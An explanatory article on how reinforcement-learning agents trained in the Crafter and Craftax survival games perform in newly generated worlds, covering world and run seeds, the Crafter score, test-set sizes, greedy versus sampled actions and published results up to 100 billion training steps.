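# How Agents Trained in Crafter and Craftax Perform in Unseen Worlds

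## What are Crafter and Craftax, and what changes with a new seed?

Crafter and Craftax are two-dimensional, Minecraft-style survival games that researchers use to train and test AI agents. Both games build a new map for every episode, so an agent that does well usually does so on maps it has never seen. It may succeed because it pursues targets, such as a diamond, and works out how to reach them wherever they are. Or it may have learned many responses that happen to fit most maps, without representing anything it has yet to reach.

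Most of these agents are trained by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. At each step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the game then gives it a new observation and a numerical reward, which is usually zero. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action based on what the agent observes and remembers. Training adjusts the network so that actions that tended to bring more reward become more likely. An episode is one playthrough, and its return is the total reward the agent collects in it. Researchers measure the length of training in steps, and agents in these games train for between one million and ten billion steps.

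### The rules of Crafter

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) presented Crafter as a small, fast relative of Minecraft, which was slow to simulate and too complex for the learning methods of the time. The world is a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The agent sees a window 9 cells wide and 7 high, centred on itself, which covers about 1.5% of the map. It receives this view as a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, with a strip at the bottom that shows its condition and inventory. Once a lake is out of view, the agent has to remember where it was or find it again.

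The agent chooses from 17 actions. Five cover standing still and moving in the four directions, one puts the agent to sleep, four place an object (a stone, a table, a furnace or a sapling) and six make a tool (a pickaxe or a sword, in wood, stone or iron). The remaining action, "do", applies to whatever the agent is facing, so it can chop a tree, mine a rock, drink from a lake or hit a zombie. The agent may choose any action at any time, but an action has no effect if the agent does not meet its requirements.

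The agent has health, food, water and rest levels, each with a maximum of 9. Food, water and rest fall over time, and the agent restores them by eating cows or grown plants, drinking, and sleeping where monsters cannot reach it. If any of these three reaches zero, health starts to fall too. Zombies attack on grassland, skeletons shoot arrows in caves, and lava kills the agent at once. At night the view shrinks and becomes noisy while more zombies appear, so a cave or a shelter built by the agent is very useful. An episode ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

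Progress takes the form of 22 achievements:

- collecting wood, stone, coal, iron, diamond, a sapling and a drink of water;
- placing a table, a furnace, a plant and a stone;
- making each of the six tools;
- eating a cow and eating a plant;
- defeating a zombie and defeating a skeleton;
- waking up after a sleep.

The agent earns +1 the first time in an episode that it unlocks each of the 22 achievements. It also loses 0.1 for every health point it loses and gains 0.1 for every point it regains. These health rewards nearly cancel, so an agent that starts with 9 health points, unlocks *A* achievements and finishes with *h* health points has a return of *A* + 0.1 × (*h* − 9), or *A* − 0.9 if it dies. As Hafner points out, rounding the return up therefore gives the number of achievements. The maximum return is 22.

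Under this reward, an agent gains nothing by collecting a second diamond or by surviving after unlocking every achievement it can. In *CrafterDojo*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) trained expert agents in Craftax-Classic, a fast reimplementation of Crafter. Under the standard reward, the expert's episodes ended early once it had no achievements left to unlock, and a network trained to imitate it lasted 324 steps per episode on average. When they added a penalty of 10 for dying, the imitating network lasted 7,191 steps. So an agent that neglects its survival late in an episode may be following the reward it was trained on.

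### From wood to diamond

Some achievements need nothing but luck and a little time. Others form a chain, and the longest one ends at the diamond. Tang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mars*, a modified version of Crafter, wrote out the original game's default recipes along with their own changes. With those amounts, the route goes as follows:

1. Collect wood from a tree, by hand.
2. Place a table, which uses 2 wood.
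3. Next to the table, make a wooden pickaxe from 1 wood. This tool can mine stone and coal.
4. Next to the table, make a stone pickaxe from 1 wood and 1 stone. This tool can mine iron.
5. Place a furnace, which uses stone.
6. With both the table and the furnace nearby, make an iron pickaxe from 1 wood, 1 coal and 1 iron.
7. Find a diamond and mine it with the iron pickaxe.

The minimum materials are 5 wood, 1 coal, 1 iron and some stone. The amount of stone is unclear because sources differ on how much the furnace needs. Tang and colleagues list 4 stones and Park and colleagues list 1, while Hafner's own table of actions requires stone but gives no quantity.

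Park and colleagues also measured how long the route takes an expert policy trained for ten billion steps. Its median times were 9 steps to the first wood, 32 to stone, 111 to iron and 712 to a diamond. Getting from iron to a diamond also requires coal, a furnace and one more tool, but these hardly account for the additional 600 steps. The policy probably spends most of that time searching and staying alive.

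The layout of the world also affects crafting. An agent can't pick up a table or furnace after placing it, so if it finds iron far from its table, it has to carry the iron back or use more wood and stone to build a new table and furnace. The better choice depends on the map, so the best sequence of actions differs between worlds even though the recipe is the same.

Eating a plant is the slowest achievement outside the main chain. Interacting with grass yields a sapling only 10% of the time. The agent must then plant it, keep monsters from ruining it, and come back several hundred steps later when it is ripe.

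### How a seed becomes a world

A computer produces "random" numbers by a fixed procedure that starts from an integer, the seed, so the same seed gives the same numbers in the same order. In Crafter, each world is determined by a world seed, which Crafter derives from the episode number and an initial seed that the researcher supplies. Episodes 1 and 2 therefore have different maps, but anyone who restarts with the same initial seed gets the same series of maps.

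The generator first uses the seed to produce smooth noise, which gives every cell a random value close to those of its neighbours. (Crafter uses a variety called OpenSimplex noise.) It then converts these values into terrain. According to *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), Craftax treats the values as heights, with water at the lowest level, followed by sand, grass and finally mountain. Because the noise is smooth, lakes and mountain ranges form continuous regions instead of scattered cells.

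The world generator places objects last, using separate random draws within each terrain. Trees have an equal chance of appearing anywhere in a forest, and skeletons anywhere in a cave. For the surface of Craftax, *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* gives ore rates of 3% for coal, 2% for iron and 0.1% for diamond. At that rate, a map with 1,000 eligible stone cells would have one diamond on average, and if the draws are independent, about 37% of such maps would have none. EnvPool's *Craftax*, the documentation of a C++ version of the games, lists a setting named "always_diamond", presumably to prevent worlds in which the last achievement is impossible.

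A new world seed changes the layout of the land, including how far away the nearest tree is, whether a lake lies between the agent and the mountains, and how much iron there is and how deep in the mountains it lies. It also changes where the creatures start and the random draws that affect their movements. It does not change the recipes, the tools each material requires, the effects of food and lava, how objects look, the set of actions or the reward.

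The statistics of the landscape also stay the same. In the default rules that Tang and colleagues set down, coal, iron, diamonds and lava all occur by stone, trees stand on grass, water has sand around it, and the player starts on grass. Every new seed draws a map from the same generator, so these regularities hold in worlds the agent has never visited. Researchers call such worlds in-distribution, and worlds from an altered generator out-of-distribution. An agent that has learned to head for grey terrain whenever it holds a pickaxe will find coal on most maps, so it is hard to tell by watching it whether it was looking for coal.

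Hafner argues that because every episode has its own world, agents can't succeed by memorising action sequences and must learn behaviour that carries over to new situations. That seems right, but it rules out only the crudest alternative to pursuing a target. Replaying memorised actions works if the world seed is fixed. In EnvPool's version, the same seed and the same actions reproduce a whole episode, including the creatures. A new seed breaks the replay, but responses that depend on what is in view still work, such as mining whatever ore is in front of the agent.

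### Craftax-Classic and Craftax

Crafter is written in ordinary Python and is slow by the standards of reinforcement learning. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rebuilt it in JAX, a library that compiles Python code to run on graphics processors. In their speed test, which timed the whole learning process on one machine, the original ran at 1,580 steps per second and the new version, Craftax-Classic, at about 405,600. At those speeds, a billion steps of training would take about a week in the original and under an hour in Craftax-Classic.

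Craftax-Classic follows the rules of Crafter with small differences. It generates terrain from Perlin noise, which is similar to the noise Crafter uses, so the maps look alike, but the same integer seed gives different maps in the two games. It allows at most three zombies, three cows and two skeletons at once. It also offers a symbolic observation as an alternative to the image. This is a list of 1,345 numbers that encodes the inventory and which block and creature occupy each visible cell. An agent given this list does not have to learn to interpret images, so its results do not show whether an agent can recognise a tree in a picture.

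The full game, Craftax, has essentially the same surface world as Craftax-Classic, plus eight floors below it connected by ladders: a dungeon, gnomish mines, sewers, vaults, troll mines, a fire realm, an ice realm and a graveyard with a final boss. The generator builds every floor anew for each episode. The game has 19 kinds of creature instead of three, and it adds armour, bows, spells, enchantments and points that the player can spend on strength, dexterity or intelligence. One of the designers, who knew the mechanics thoroughly, played for about five hours before completing every achievement in a single run.

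| | Crafter | Craftax-Classic | Craftax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | one grid, 64 × 64 | one grid, 64 × 64 | nine floors, 48 × 48 each |
| Visible window | 9 × 7 | 9 × 7 | 11 × 9 |
| Actions | 17 | 17 | 43 |
| Achievements | 22 | 22 | 65 (67 in the itemised list) |
| Maximum reward from achievements | 22 | 22 | 226 |
| Time limit (steps) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Matthews and colleagues say Craftax has 65 achievements, and later work tends to repeat that number, but their itemised list has 67. Those 67 add up to the maximum reward of 226: 25 basic achievements worth 1 each, 18 intermediate ones worth 3, 15 advanced ones worth 5 and 9 very advanced ones worth 8. All 22 of the original Crafter achievements are in the basic group. When a paper reports Craftax results as a percentage of the maximum reward, an agent that completed only those 22 would score under 10%.

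In early experiments with Craftax, every achievement was worth 1, and agents learned to stay out of the dungeons because they usually died soon after going down. Matthews and colleagues increased the rewards for harder achievements to make the descent worth the risk. As in Crafter, an agent loses 0.1 reward for each point of health lost and gains 0.1 for each point recovered.

Craftax varies the effects of potions as well as the map. Potions come in six colours, and at the start of every episode the game shuffles which colour has which of six effects, giving 720 possible assignments. The agent can't rely on what the red potion did in the last episode, so it has to drink one, notice the result and remember it until the episode ends. Rules rarely change between episodes in these games. But the agent meets this change throughout training, so it can learn to experiment with potions. That makes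 it a much milder test than a rule that changes for the first time after training.

Generating nine floors takes a lot of computation, so Matthews and colleagues don't generate a new world for every copy of the game at every step. They train on many copies in parallel, typically 1,024, and at each step generate one new world for every 16 copies, or 64 in total. These worlds go to the copies that have just finished an episode. Two copies receive the same world only if more than 64 episodes end on the same step, and they put the chance of that below one in ten billion. Under the default settings, a training agent practically never gets the same map twice.

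### World seeds and run seeds

The word "seed" has a second meaning in this literature, and confusing the two leads to serious misreadings. A run seed fixes the randomness in one training run, including the network's starting weights, the agent's exploratory actions, and the order in which it processes its experience. Two runs of the same method can produce rather different policies, so researchers repeat the training with several run seeds and report the average and the spread.

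In papers on Crafter or Craftax, results over "10 seeds" nearly always means results over ten training runs. Hafner trained each method with ten random seeds, and each run went through many worlds. In one set of experiments, Matthews and colleagues tested their agents on a fixed set of 20 worlds and averaged over 10 independent runs. Testing on 20 worlds helps measure how well a policy copes with different maps, while repeating the training 10 times helps measure how reliably the method produces such a policy. Ten runs that all trained and tested in one world would give usable error bars but no information about performance on new maps.

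Some studies fix the world seed during training. In the Crafter experiments of *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025), agents first train in a single world and then face worlds with random seeds. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies language-model agents that write reusable programs, instead uses a new Crafter world for every training episode. Each method gets three training runs of 200 episodes, and all methods are then tested in the same 30 worlds, which are held out from training.

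Park and colleagues deliberately varied the run seeds. Their first dataset recorded expert play in 20,000 worlds, one per episode, but the experts came from only two training runs, one for each of two reward schemes. To test whether this made the data too narrow, they trained four experts per scheme, generated a second dataset of the same size, and compared networks that learned from each. On the Crafter score, a summary of success rates out of 100, the larger network reached 97.7 with one run per scheme and 96.9 with four. Extra runs added little when the data covered so many worlds and two kinds of expert.

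In practice, one integer can set both kinds of seed, because researchers often pass a single value to a program that uses it for everything. Changing the run seed may then also change the series of training worlds. This can spoil a test of transfer. According to EnvPool's documentation, each parallel copy of the game starts from the supplied seed plus the copy's number, so 32 copies with seed 0 open on worlds 0 to 31. If someone trained that way and then tested with 32 copies and seed 1, the test would open on worlds 1 to 32, and the agent would already have played 31 of them. In the full game, the image and symbolic versions can also generate different worlds from the same seed, so a list of held-out seeds is only meaningful together with the exact version of the game used.

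## Do published scores measure performance in unseen worlds?

For the most part, published scores do measure performance in unseen worlds. The original Crafter benchmark has no separate test set, but every training episode takes place in a world the agent has not seen before. The scores are an imperfect measure because they average over everything the agent did while it was still learning. Later studies often test the agent after training instead, and they report several kinds of percentages that are easy to confuse.

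### The original protocol

Under Hafner's protocol, an agent trains for one million steps. Its success rate for an achievement is the share of all training episodes in which it unlocked the achievement at least once. This includes the earliest episodes, when the agent acts more or less at random. The reported return covers only the episodes in the last 100,000 steps. *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023) kept both conventions.

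Hafner set a small budget because a large one would turn the benchmark into a comparison of computing resources. Matthews and colleagues point out that, as a result, Crafter has mostly tested how much an agent can learn from little experience. Two methods that end up with equally good policies will get different scores if one learned faster.

### Why training episodes can serve as a test

A network usually performs better on its training data than on new data, because it may have memorised the examples. This does not inflate scores in Crafter, because the agent plays in each new world before learning from it.

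Let R(π, w) be the return of policy π in world w, and let J(π) be the policy's average return over all the worlds the generator can produce. The policy at the start of episode *k*, written π_k, depends only on the worlds of earlier episodes. The generator produces the next world, w_k, without regard to any of them. So, for whatever policy the agent has reached by then,

E[R(π_k, w_k) | π_k] = J(π_k).

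The return from one episode is a very noisy estimate of J, but it has no bias towards worlds the agent already knows, with one small exception. Many methods update the network during an episode, so by the end of a long one the policy has learned a little from the same world. Freezing the policy before testing removes this problem.

Averaging over all of training distorts the scores more. Suppose an agent never finds a diamond in the first 90% of its episodes and finds one in 20% of the rest. Its published success rate would be 2%, though the finished policy succeeds 20% of the time. There is a smaller gap in Hafner's own results for DreamerV2, a method that learns a model of the game and trains its policy inside that model. Its 22 success rates add up to 7.8 achievements per episode over the whole run, but its return over the last 100,000 steps was 9.0. That return means at least 9 achievements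 per episode, because the health rewards can't add up to more than zero.

The average also gives each episode equal weight, however long it lasted. A phase of training in which the agent dies quickly produces many short episodes, so it affects the average more than it would if episodes were weighted by their number of steps.

The average errs in the opposite direction when an agent completes an achievement less often later in training. In the full Craftax game, Matthews and colleagues found that agents defeated zombies less often as training went on, because zombies live only on the surface and the stronger agents spent their time underground.

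The fresh-draw argument fails if training reuses worlds. If a researcher trains an agent on a fixed pool of 200 world seeds, every training episode after the first pass takes place in a world the agent has already seen, so measuring how well it copes with new worlds requires testing it on seeds outside the pool. Some training methods also store worlds and replay or edit them, and returns in those worlds can be much higher than in ordinary ones.

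### The Crafter score is not a percentage of the maximum

Hafner combines the 22 success rates into one number, the Crafter score:

S = exp((1/N) Σ ln(1 + s_i)) − 1

Here N is 22 and s_i is the success rate for achievement *i*, as a percentage from 0 to 100. The score comes from adding 1 to each rate, taking the geometric mean of the results and subtracting 1. Without the added 1, a single rate of zero would make the whole score zero.

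Because of the logarithm, the score rises more when an agent begins to unlock a rare achievement than when it improves at a common one. If an agent goes from collecting diamonds in 0% of episodes to 1%, the diamond term rises from ln 1 = 0 to ln 2 = 0.693. If it goes from collecting wood in 90% of episodes to 95%, the wood term rises from ln 91 = 4.511 to ln 96 = 4.564, a gain of 0.053. The diamond improvement therefore counts about 13 times as much. An agent with a score of 10.0 would rise to about 10.35 with the diamond improvement and to about 10.03 with the wood improvement.

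Return instead ranks the wood higher, because the wood adds 0.05 achievements per episode and the diamonds add 0.01. Hafner uses these two cases to justify the score, arguing that a first diamond is real progress, unlike a little more wood.

This can change which method looks better. Hafner tested PPO, a widely used method that improves the policy directly, and Rainbow, which estimates how much reward each action will lead to. Judging by their success rates, Rainbow unlocked 5.2 achievements per episode over all of training and PPO unlocked 4.6. But PPO had the slightly higher Crafter score, 4.6% against 4.3%. PPO made a wooden pickaxe in 21% of episodes, compared with Rainbow's 5%, and occasionally mined stone and coal. Rainbow gained most from defeating zombies, which it did in 40% of episodes and PPO in 2%. Rainbow also collected and planted saplings more often, by a combined 0.6 achievements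 per episode, but this had little effect on the score because PPO already did both in about two-thirds of episodes. PPO's rare successes at mining and placing stone added less than 0.05 achievements per episode, yet they affected the score about three times as much as Rainbow's lead in saplings.

The two measures can differ even more. For example, one hypothetical agent always unlocks the same 11 achievements and never the other 11, while another unlocks each of the 22 in half of its episodes. Both average 11 achievements per episode, or 50% of the maximum, but the first has a Crafter score of 9.0% and the second has a score of 50%.

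Published results use different measures. Matthews and colleagues report return in the full Craftax game as a percentage of the maximum. Huang and colleagues report the average fraction of Crafter's 22 achievements unlocked, with a limit of 2,000 actions per episode instead of the usual 10,000. The same DreamerV2 agents have a score of 10.0% and a return of 9.0, which is 41% of 22. A reader who compares one paper's score with another's percentage of maximum return could therefore mistake a difference in measures for a fourfold improvement.

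Scores from two papers may not be comparable even if both use the same formula. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) reports Crafter scores after 10 million steps, ten times the original budget. The order of averaging also changes the score slightly. Hafner calculates a score for each training run and then averages the scores, which gives DreamerV2 10.0%. Averaging its success rates over the ten runs first and then applying the formula gives 10.8%.

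### How many test worlds are enough?

The alternative to scoring the whole of training is to freeze a policy and run it in worlds kept out of training. Its success rate is then an estimate, because another selection of worlds would have given a somewhat different result. If *n* worlds are independent draws from the generator, with one episode in each, and the true success rate is *p*, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true rate of 30%:

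| Test worlds | Standard error (percentage points) | Range covering about 95% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.2 | 10% to 50% |
| 2,048 | 1.0 | 28% to 32% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 29% to 31% |

Halving the error takes four times as many worlds. Matthews and colleagues tested all ten training runs on the same 20 worlds, so a shortage of diamonds on those maps would have lowered every run's results.

Small tests are least reliable for rare events. Gallego (2026), in *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax*, had AI coding agents write and improve a program that plays Craftax, then tested 25 frozen versions in 2,048 new worlds. One early version reached the game's last floor in six of them (0.29%). A 20-world test would have missed this ability about 94% of the time. This is a problem for the Crafter score, which depends heavily on rare achievements. An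 agent that collects diamonds in 1% of worlds will collect none in 82% of 20-world tests. In most of the other tests, it will collect them in one world, which gives a measured rate of 5%.

A researcher needs fewer worlds to compare two policies if both play in the same ones. Some maps are hard for every policy, and subtracting one result from the other cancels that part of the variation. Gallego paired policies this way during development, starting both from the same state with the same random seed. The pairing is imperfect because once the policies choose different actions, they also meet different random events.

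If a researcher uses test results to choose the best version of an agent, that version's results will be too optimistic, because some of its apparent advantage will be luck. Gallego avoided this by freezing all 25 versions before running any of them in the test worlds.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum*, tested each Craftax agent ten times in each of 1,024 worlds. Repeating episodes averages out luck in the agent's actions and the creatures' movements, but the 10,240 episodes cover only 1,024 maps, so they estimate performance across worlds less precisely than 10,240 episodes in separate worlds would.

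Using more worlds does not remove the variation between training runs. Zhu and colleagues trained three agents with their method and got an average return of 46.70, with a standard deviation of 0.57 between the agents. Three more runs of the same method averaged 46.08 on the same test worlds, with a standard deviation of 1.23.

### The generalization gap

When an agent trains on a limited set of worlds, researchers usually report a generalization gap, which is the agent's average return on the training worlds minus its average return on held-out worlds. A large positive gap suggests the agent has learned facts that hold only in its training worlds, such as which way to walk from the start to find iron.

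In standard Crafter training, the gap between scores in training worlds and unseen worlds should be close to zero because the agent hardly ever sees the same map twice. A gap near zero doesn't mean that the agent plays well, since an agent that acts at random also has an expected gap of zero if the two sets of worlds are equally hard.

A zero gap also doesn't show how an agent would perform under changed rules. One agent might gather exactly two pieces of wood and then place a table, while another gathers wood until it has enough for a table. As long as a table requires two pieces, they behave alike in every world, and both have a gap of zero. If the requirement rises to four, the first agent gets stuck. Testing on more new maps with the old recipe wouldn't reveal this difference, because both averages in the gap come from worlds with the same recipe. More generally, a trained reflex and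 the pursuit of a target produce the same gap if they lead to the same actions under the usual rules.

### Which action, and compared with what?

Most of these policies give each available action a probability, so a tester has to decide how to choose actions from those probabilities. The tester can sample, so that an action with a probability of 30% is chosen 30% of the time, or always take the most probable action, which researchers call greedy play. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, found that this decision could make a competent agent do worse than chance.

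ProcGen is a suite of 16 simple video games that generate their levels from seeds, much as Crafter generates worlds. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels in each of eight games, for 8 million steps, and tested them on 100 held-out levels. Each game had six training runs, three with each of two network designs. Every trained agent played with both sampled and greedy actions. Keshari also measured the random floor, which is the return of an agent that picks all actions with equal probability, using the same levels and the same way of counting episodes.

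These are the average returns on held-out levels for five of the games:

| Game | Random floor | Sampled actions | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In miner, the agents scored five times the floor when they sampled their actions, but all six scored below it when they played greedily. In fruitbot, greedy play was better, so no fixed correction can convert between sampled and greedy scores.

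A plausible explanation for the collapse in miner is that greedy agents get stuck. If a policy gives "left" a probability of 30% and "right" 28%, an agent that samples will soon try both, while a greedy agent will go left every time, even if the way is blocked. Keshari also considered whether duplicate actions were to blame. Several of ProcGen's 15 actions do the same thing in some games, so the probability of moving left might be split over three actions, and a greedy agent would then choose a less likely move. But adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing didn't restore the greedy agents' performance, and their return in miner was 0.47. This is evidence against the second explanation, but it doesn't prove that the agents get stuck.

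Heist shows why the floor is needed. The game gives a reward of 10 for completing a level and 0 otherwise, so the agents completed about 29% of held-out levels when they sampled their actions, and random play completed about 32%, a difference well within the noise. Without the floor, 29% might look like modest transfer, especially next to the greedy agents' 5%. Keshari also trained heist agents for 25 million steps, with more copies of the game in parallel. Their return rose to 6.94 on training levels, about twice the floor there, but was 3.00 on held-out levels, still no better than random play, so what they had learned did not measurably help on new levels.

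The gap is hard to interpret without these reference points. In miner, it was 1.55 when agents sampled their actions and only 0.61 when they acted greedily, but the greedy agents played far worse. Their return was 1.21 on training levels and 0.60 on held-out ones, so it had little room to fall. Even random play had a gap of 0.39 in heist, presumably because the training levels in the test happened to be slightly easier. Keshari therefore measures the floor on both sets of levels.

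Researchers seldom state which action rule they use. Keshari examined the published code of twelve ProcGen projects, eleven of which test on held-out levels. All eleven sampled actions for agents of this kind, but in nine the test code doesn't set the rule, so it comes from a default or from the training code. Six of them also report a running average over recent test episodes, played while the policy was still changing, so the score doesn't measure any single version of the agent. Crafter's original success rates also average over episodes played while the policy was changing, but over a much longer period.

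### What carries over to Crafter and Craftax

Keshari ran no experiments in Crafter or Craftax. The advice to state how the agent chooses actions and to measure a random policy's score applies to any test of a policy, but Keshari's figures come from agents with modest training on 200 fixed levels and may not resemble results with an endless supply of worlds.

Crafter has had a random baseline from the start, and it is higher than one might expect. Hafner's random agent had a return of 2.1, about 10% of the maximum, and a Crafter score of 1.6%. It woke up from sleep in 93.6% of episodes, slightly more often than DreamerV2 did after a million training steps. It also collected a sapling in 50.2% of episodes and wood in 24.4%. A high success rate for waking up is therefore not evidence of learning, but even a few percent for mining stone is, because the random agent's rate for that was 0.0%.

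It seems that no one has tested whether greedy play could push a Crafter agent below this floor. An action has no effect when its requirements aren't met, so a greedy agent could get stuck repeatedly trying to make a pickaxe without wood. But daylight, hunger and passing creatures keep changing what the agent observes, which may be enough to break the loop. Agents with a memory might also learn to try something else.

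The choice between greedy and sampled actions probably matters less for strong policies. In *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents*, Admoni, Ziser and colleagues (2026) took two trained Craftax agents and, at intervals during play, sampled seven continuations from the same moment. All seven began with the same action at 84.9% of these moments for the stronger agent, but at only 15.1% for the weaker one. When all seven samples agree, the shared action is very likely the greedy one, so the two rules would mostly pick the same action for the stronger agent. Occasional differences could still add up over a long episode, however. The experiment did not include greedy play, so it can't show whether the choice affects strong agents' scores less.

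That experiment mainly tested how much an agent's return could rise without any change to its policy. Admoni and colleagues ran each of the seven continuations for 20 steps, kept the most promising one and continued the game from its end. This raised the stronger agent's average return from 32.09 to 36.21. Most of the gain came from luck, because the procedure could discard a continuation in which a monster happened to attack and keep one in which it didn't. When all seven continuations received the same random events, the return was 31.53, no better than ordinary play, although this comparison used only 30 episodes per condition. A published return can therefore rise by an eighth because the tester could rewind the game, even though the agent is no better at handling new worlds.

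## How much do agents achieve in new worlds?

In Craftax-Classic, the longest-trained agents now reach 20 of the 22 achievements in almost every new world. They reach the other two, collecting a diamond and eating a plant, much less often. In the full Craftax game, the best learned policies earn about a fifth of the maximum reward and make no real progress on the deepest floors. These shortfalls also appear during training, so they mostly reflect what agents fail to learn rather than a failure to carry skills over to new maps.

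### One million steps

In Hafner's first results, agents scored far below people. Five human experts, who had the instructions and several hours of practice, reached a Crafter score of 50.5% over 100 recorded games, while DreamerV2 scored 10.0% after a million steps. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents because their scores include their first episodes. Even the experts unlocked all 22 achievements in only 5 of the 100 games, collected a diamond in 12 and ate a plant in 8.

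Some of the gap came from poorly chosen training settings. In *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game*, Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022) kept Hafner's PPO agent and its network but tuned settings such as the batch size. The score rose from 4.6% to 10.3%, level with DreamerV2. A much larger network raised it to 11.6%. After 20 million training steps, these two agents scored 29.1% and 30.5%. By then, the agent with the larger network had at least occasionally reached every achievement except the diamond.

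The next gains at one million steps came from better world models. In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict what the agent would see next, then trained the policy on both real play and play simulated by the transformer. Their agent earned 67.4% of the maximum return in Craftax-Classic, compared with 53.2% for DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, and 65.0% for human experts.

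Imagined play has its own errors, such as cows that split in two or trees that vanish. In *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2026) reduced these errors by letting the model copy parts of the previous frame instead of generating everything. They reported a new best return of 72.5%. Most of the improvement came from a better encoding of where and when each part of the image appeared, which raised the return from 68.6% to 71.9%, and copying added the other 0.6 points.

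| Agent | Game | Training steps | Crafter score | Return, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Crafter | none | 1.6% | 10% |
| PPO, Hafner | Crafter | 1 million | 4.6% | 19% |
| DreamerV2, Hafner | Crafter | 1 million | 10.0% | 41% |
| Tuned PPO, Stanić and colleagues | Crafter | 1 million | 10.3–11.6% | not given |
| Tuned PPO, Stanić and colleagues | Crafter | 20 million | 29.1–30.5% | not given |
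| World model, Dedieu and colleagues | Craftax-Classic | 1 million | 27.9% | 67.4% |
| World model, Kim and colleagues | Craftax-Classic | 1 million | 35.6% | 72.5% |
| Human experts, Hafner | Crafter | hours of practice | 50.5% | 65.0% |

Agents are ahead of people on return but well behind on the Crafter score, which gives more weight to rare achievements. The human players played the original Crafter, so the agents and people were playing different versions of the game. On the other hand, a million steps is only about two days of continuous play at five steps per second, which is roughly a human pace.

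### Billions of steps

Craftax-Classic allowed researchers to train for far longer. Matthews and colleagues trained a PPO agent with memory on symbolic observations for a billion steps, equivalent to more than six years of continuous human play. It reached about 90% of the maximum return. The agent completed 20 achievements reliably and collected diamonds fairly often, but it very rarely ate a plant. Since 20 of the 22 achievements make up 91% of the total, one can infer little about the last two from a return near 90%.

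Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, continued one PPO run in Craftax-Classic to 100 billion steps. Their agent also used the symbolic observation but had no memory. These are its success rates for some of the achievements, in percent, next to those of Hafner's human experts in the original game:

| Achievement | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | Humans |
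|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 89.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Collect stone | 1.6 | 76.8 | 97.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Collect iron | 0 | 0.9 | 76.5 | 93.4 | 98.3 | 100 | 53 |
| Make iron sword | 0 | 0 | 45.8 | 90.1 | 98.3 | 100 | 22 |
| Make iron pickaxe | 0 | 0 | 35.3 | 74.4 | 96.6 | 94.4 | 26 |
| Collect diamond | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 14.9 | 30.5 | 41.7 | 12 |
| Eat plant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 20.3 | 52.8 | 8 |

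Adding up all 22 rates gives 5.0 achievements per episode at one million training steps, 12.0 at ten million, 17.3 at 100 million and 19.1 at a billion. The total rose to 20.3 at 10 billion steps and 20.8 at 100 billion. By 10 billion steps, the diamond and the plant accounted for most of the shortfall.

The later columns are noisy because they seem to cover few episodes. Every rate at 100 billion steps is a multiple of 1/36, which suggests 36 episodes, and the rates at 10 billion steps are consistent with 59. With samples this small, the rise in diamonds could be luck, but the rise in eating plants is too large for that. A larger test of the agent at 10 billion steps, with 10,000 episodes, found a diamond rate of 35.0%. There was also only one training run, so another run might have given a different pattern of achievements.

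The episode counts indicate that the agent learned to survive longer. Each column covers one batch of 65,536 steps, and the rates at ten million training steps are consistent with 220 episodes in the batch. Episodes therefore averaged roughly 300 steps at ten million training steps and 1,800 at 100 billion.

### Why diamonds and plants stay rare

Early in training, the long chain of prerequisites holds the agent back. At 100 million steps, Naderi's agent made an iron pickaxe in only 35% of episodes, so it could hardly have collected many diamonds. By 10 billion steps, it made the pickaxe in nearly every episode but found a diamond in only about a third of those episodes. The human experts usually failed before making an iron pickaxe. They made one in 26 games and collected a diamond in 12 of those.

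Eating a plant has simple prerequisites, but keeping the plant safe until it ripens is difficult. After 10 billion steps, Naderi's agent planted a sapling in 98% of episodes but ate a ripe plant in 20%.

Much of the difficulty in collecting diamonds is finding them. *SCALAR* (2026) uses a language model to plan which skills an agent should learn. It reports that most of the methods it was compared with collected a diamond in 35–40% of Craftax-Classic episodes. Every map has at least one diamond, and *SCALAR* attributes the failures to the size of the map, which takes longer to explore than agents usually survive.

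That explanation is plausible, but agents die early partly because of the reward, so short survival is not a fixed limit. In Craftax-Classic, stepping into lava ends the episode with no loss of reward, while a starving agent loses 0.1 reward for each health point it loses. Naderi and colleagues found that 69% of their agent's episodes ended in lava, as did 64% of the episodes in which it had not yet collected a diamond. These deaths were probably not accidents, because food, water or energy was at two or below just before 99.2% of them.

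The way training values future rewards can explain this. PPO multiplies a reward *n* steps away by γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor that Naderi and colleagues set to 0.99. Park and colleagues' expert, described earlier, took about 600 steps to get from its first iron to a diamond. At that distance the diamond is worth 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.0024, while losing one health point immediately subtracts 0.1, about forty times as much. An agent that is close to starving and sees no diamond may therefore get a higher discounted return by walking into the lava.

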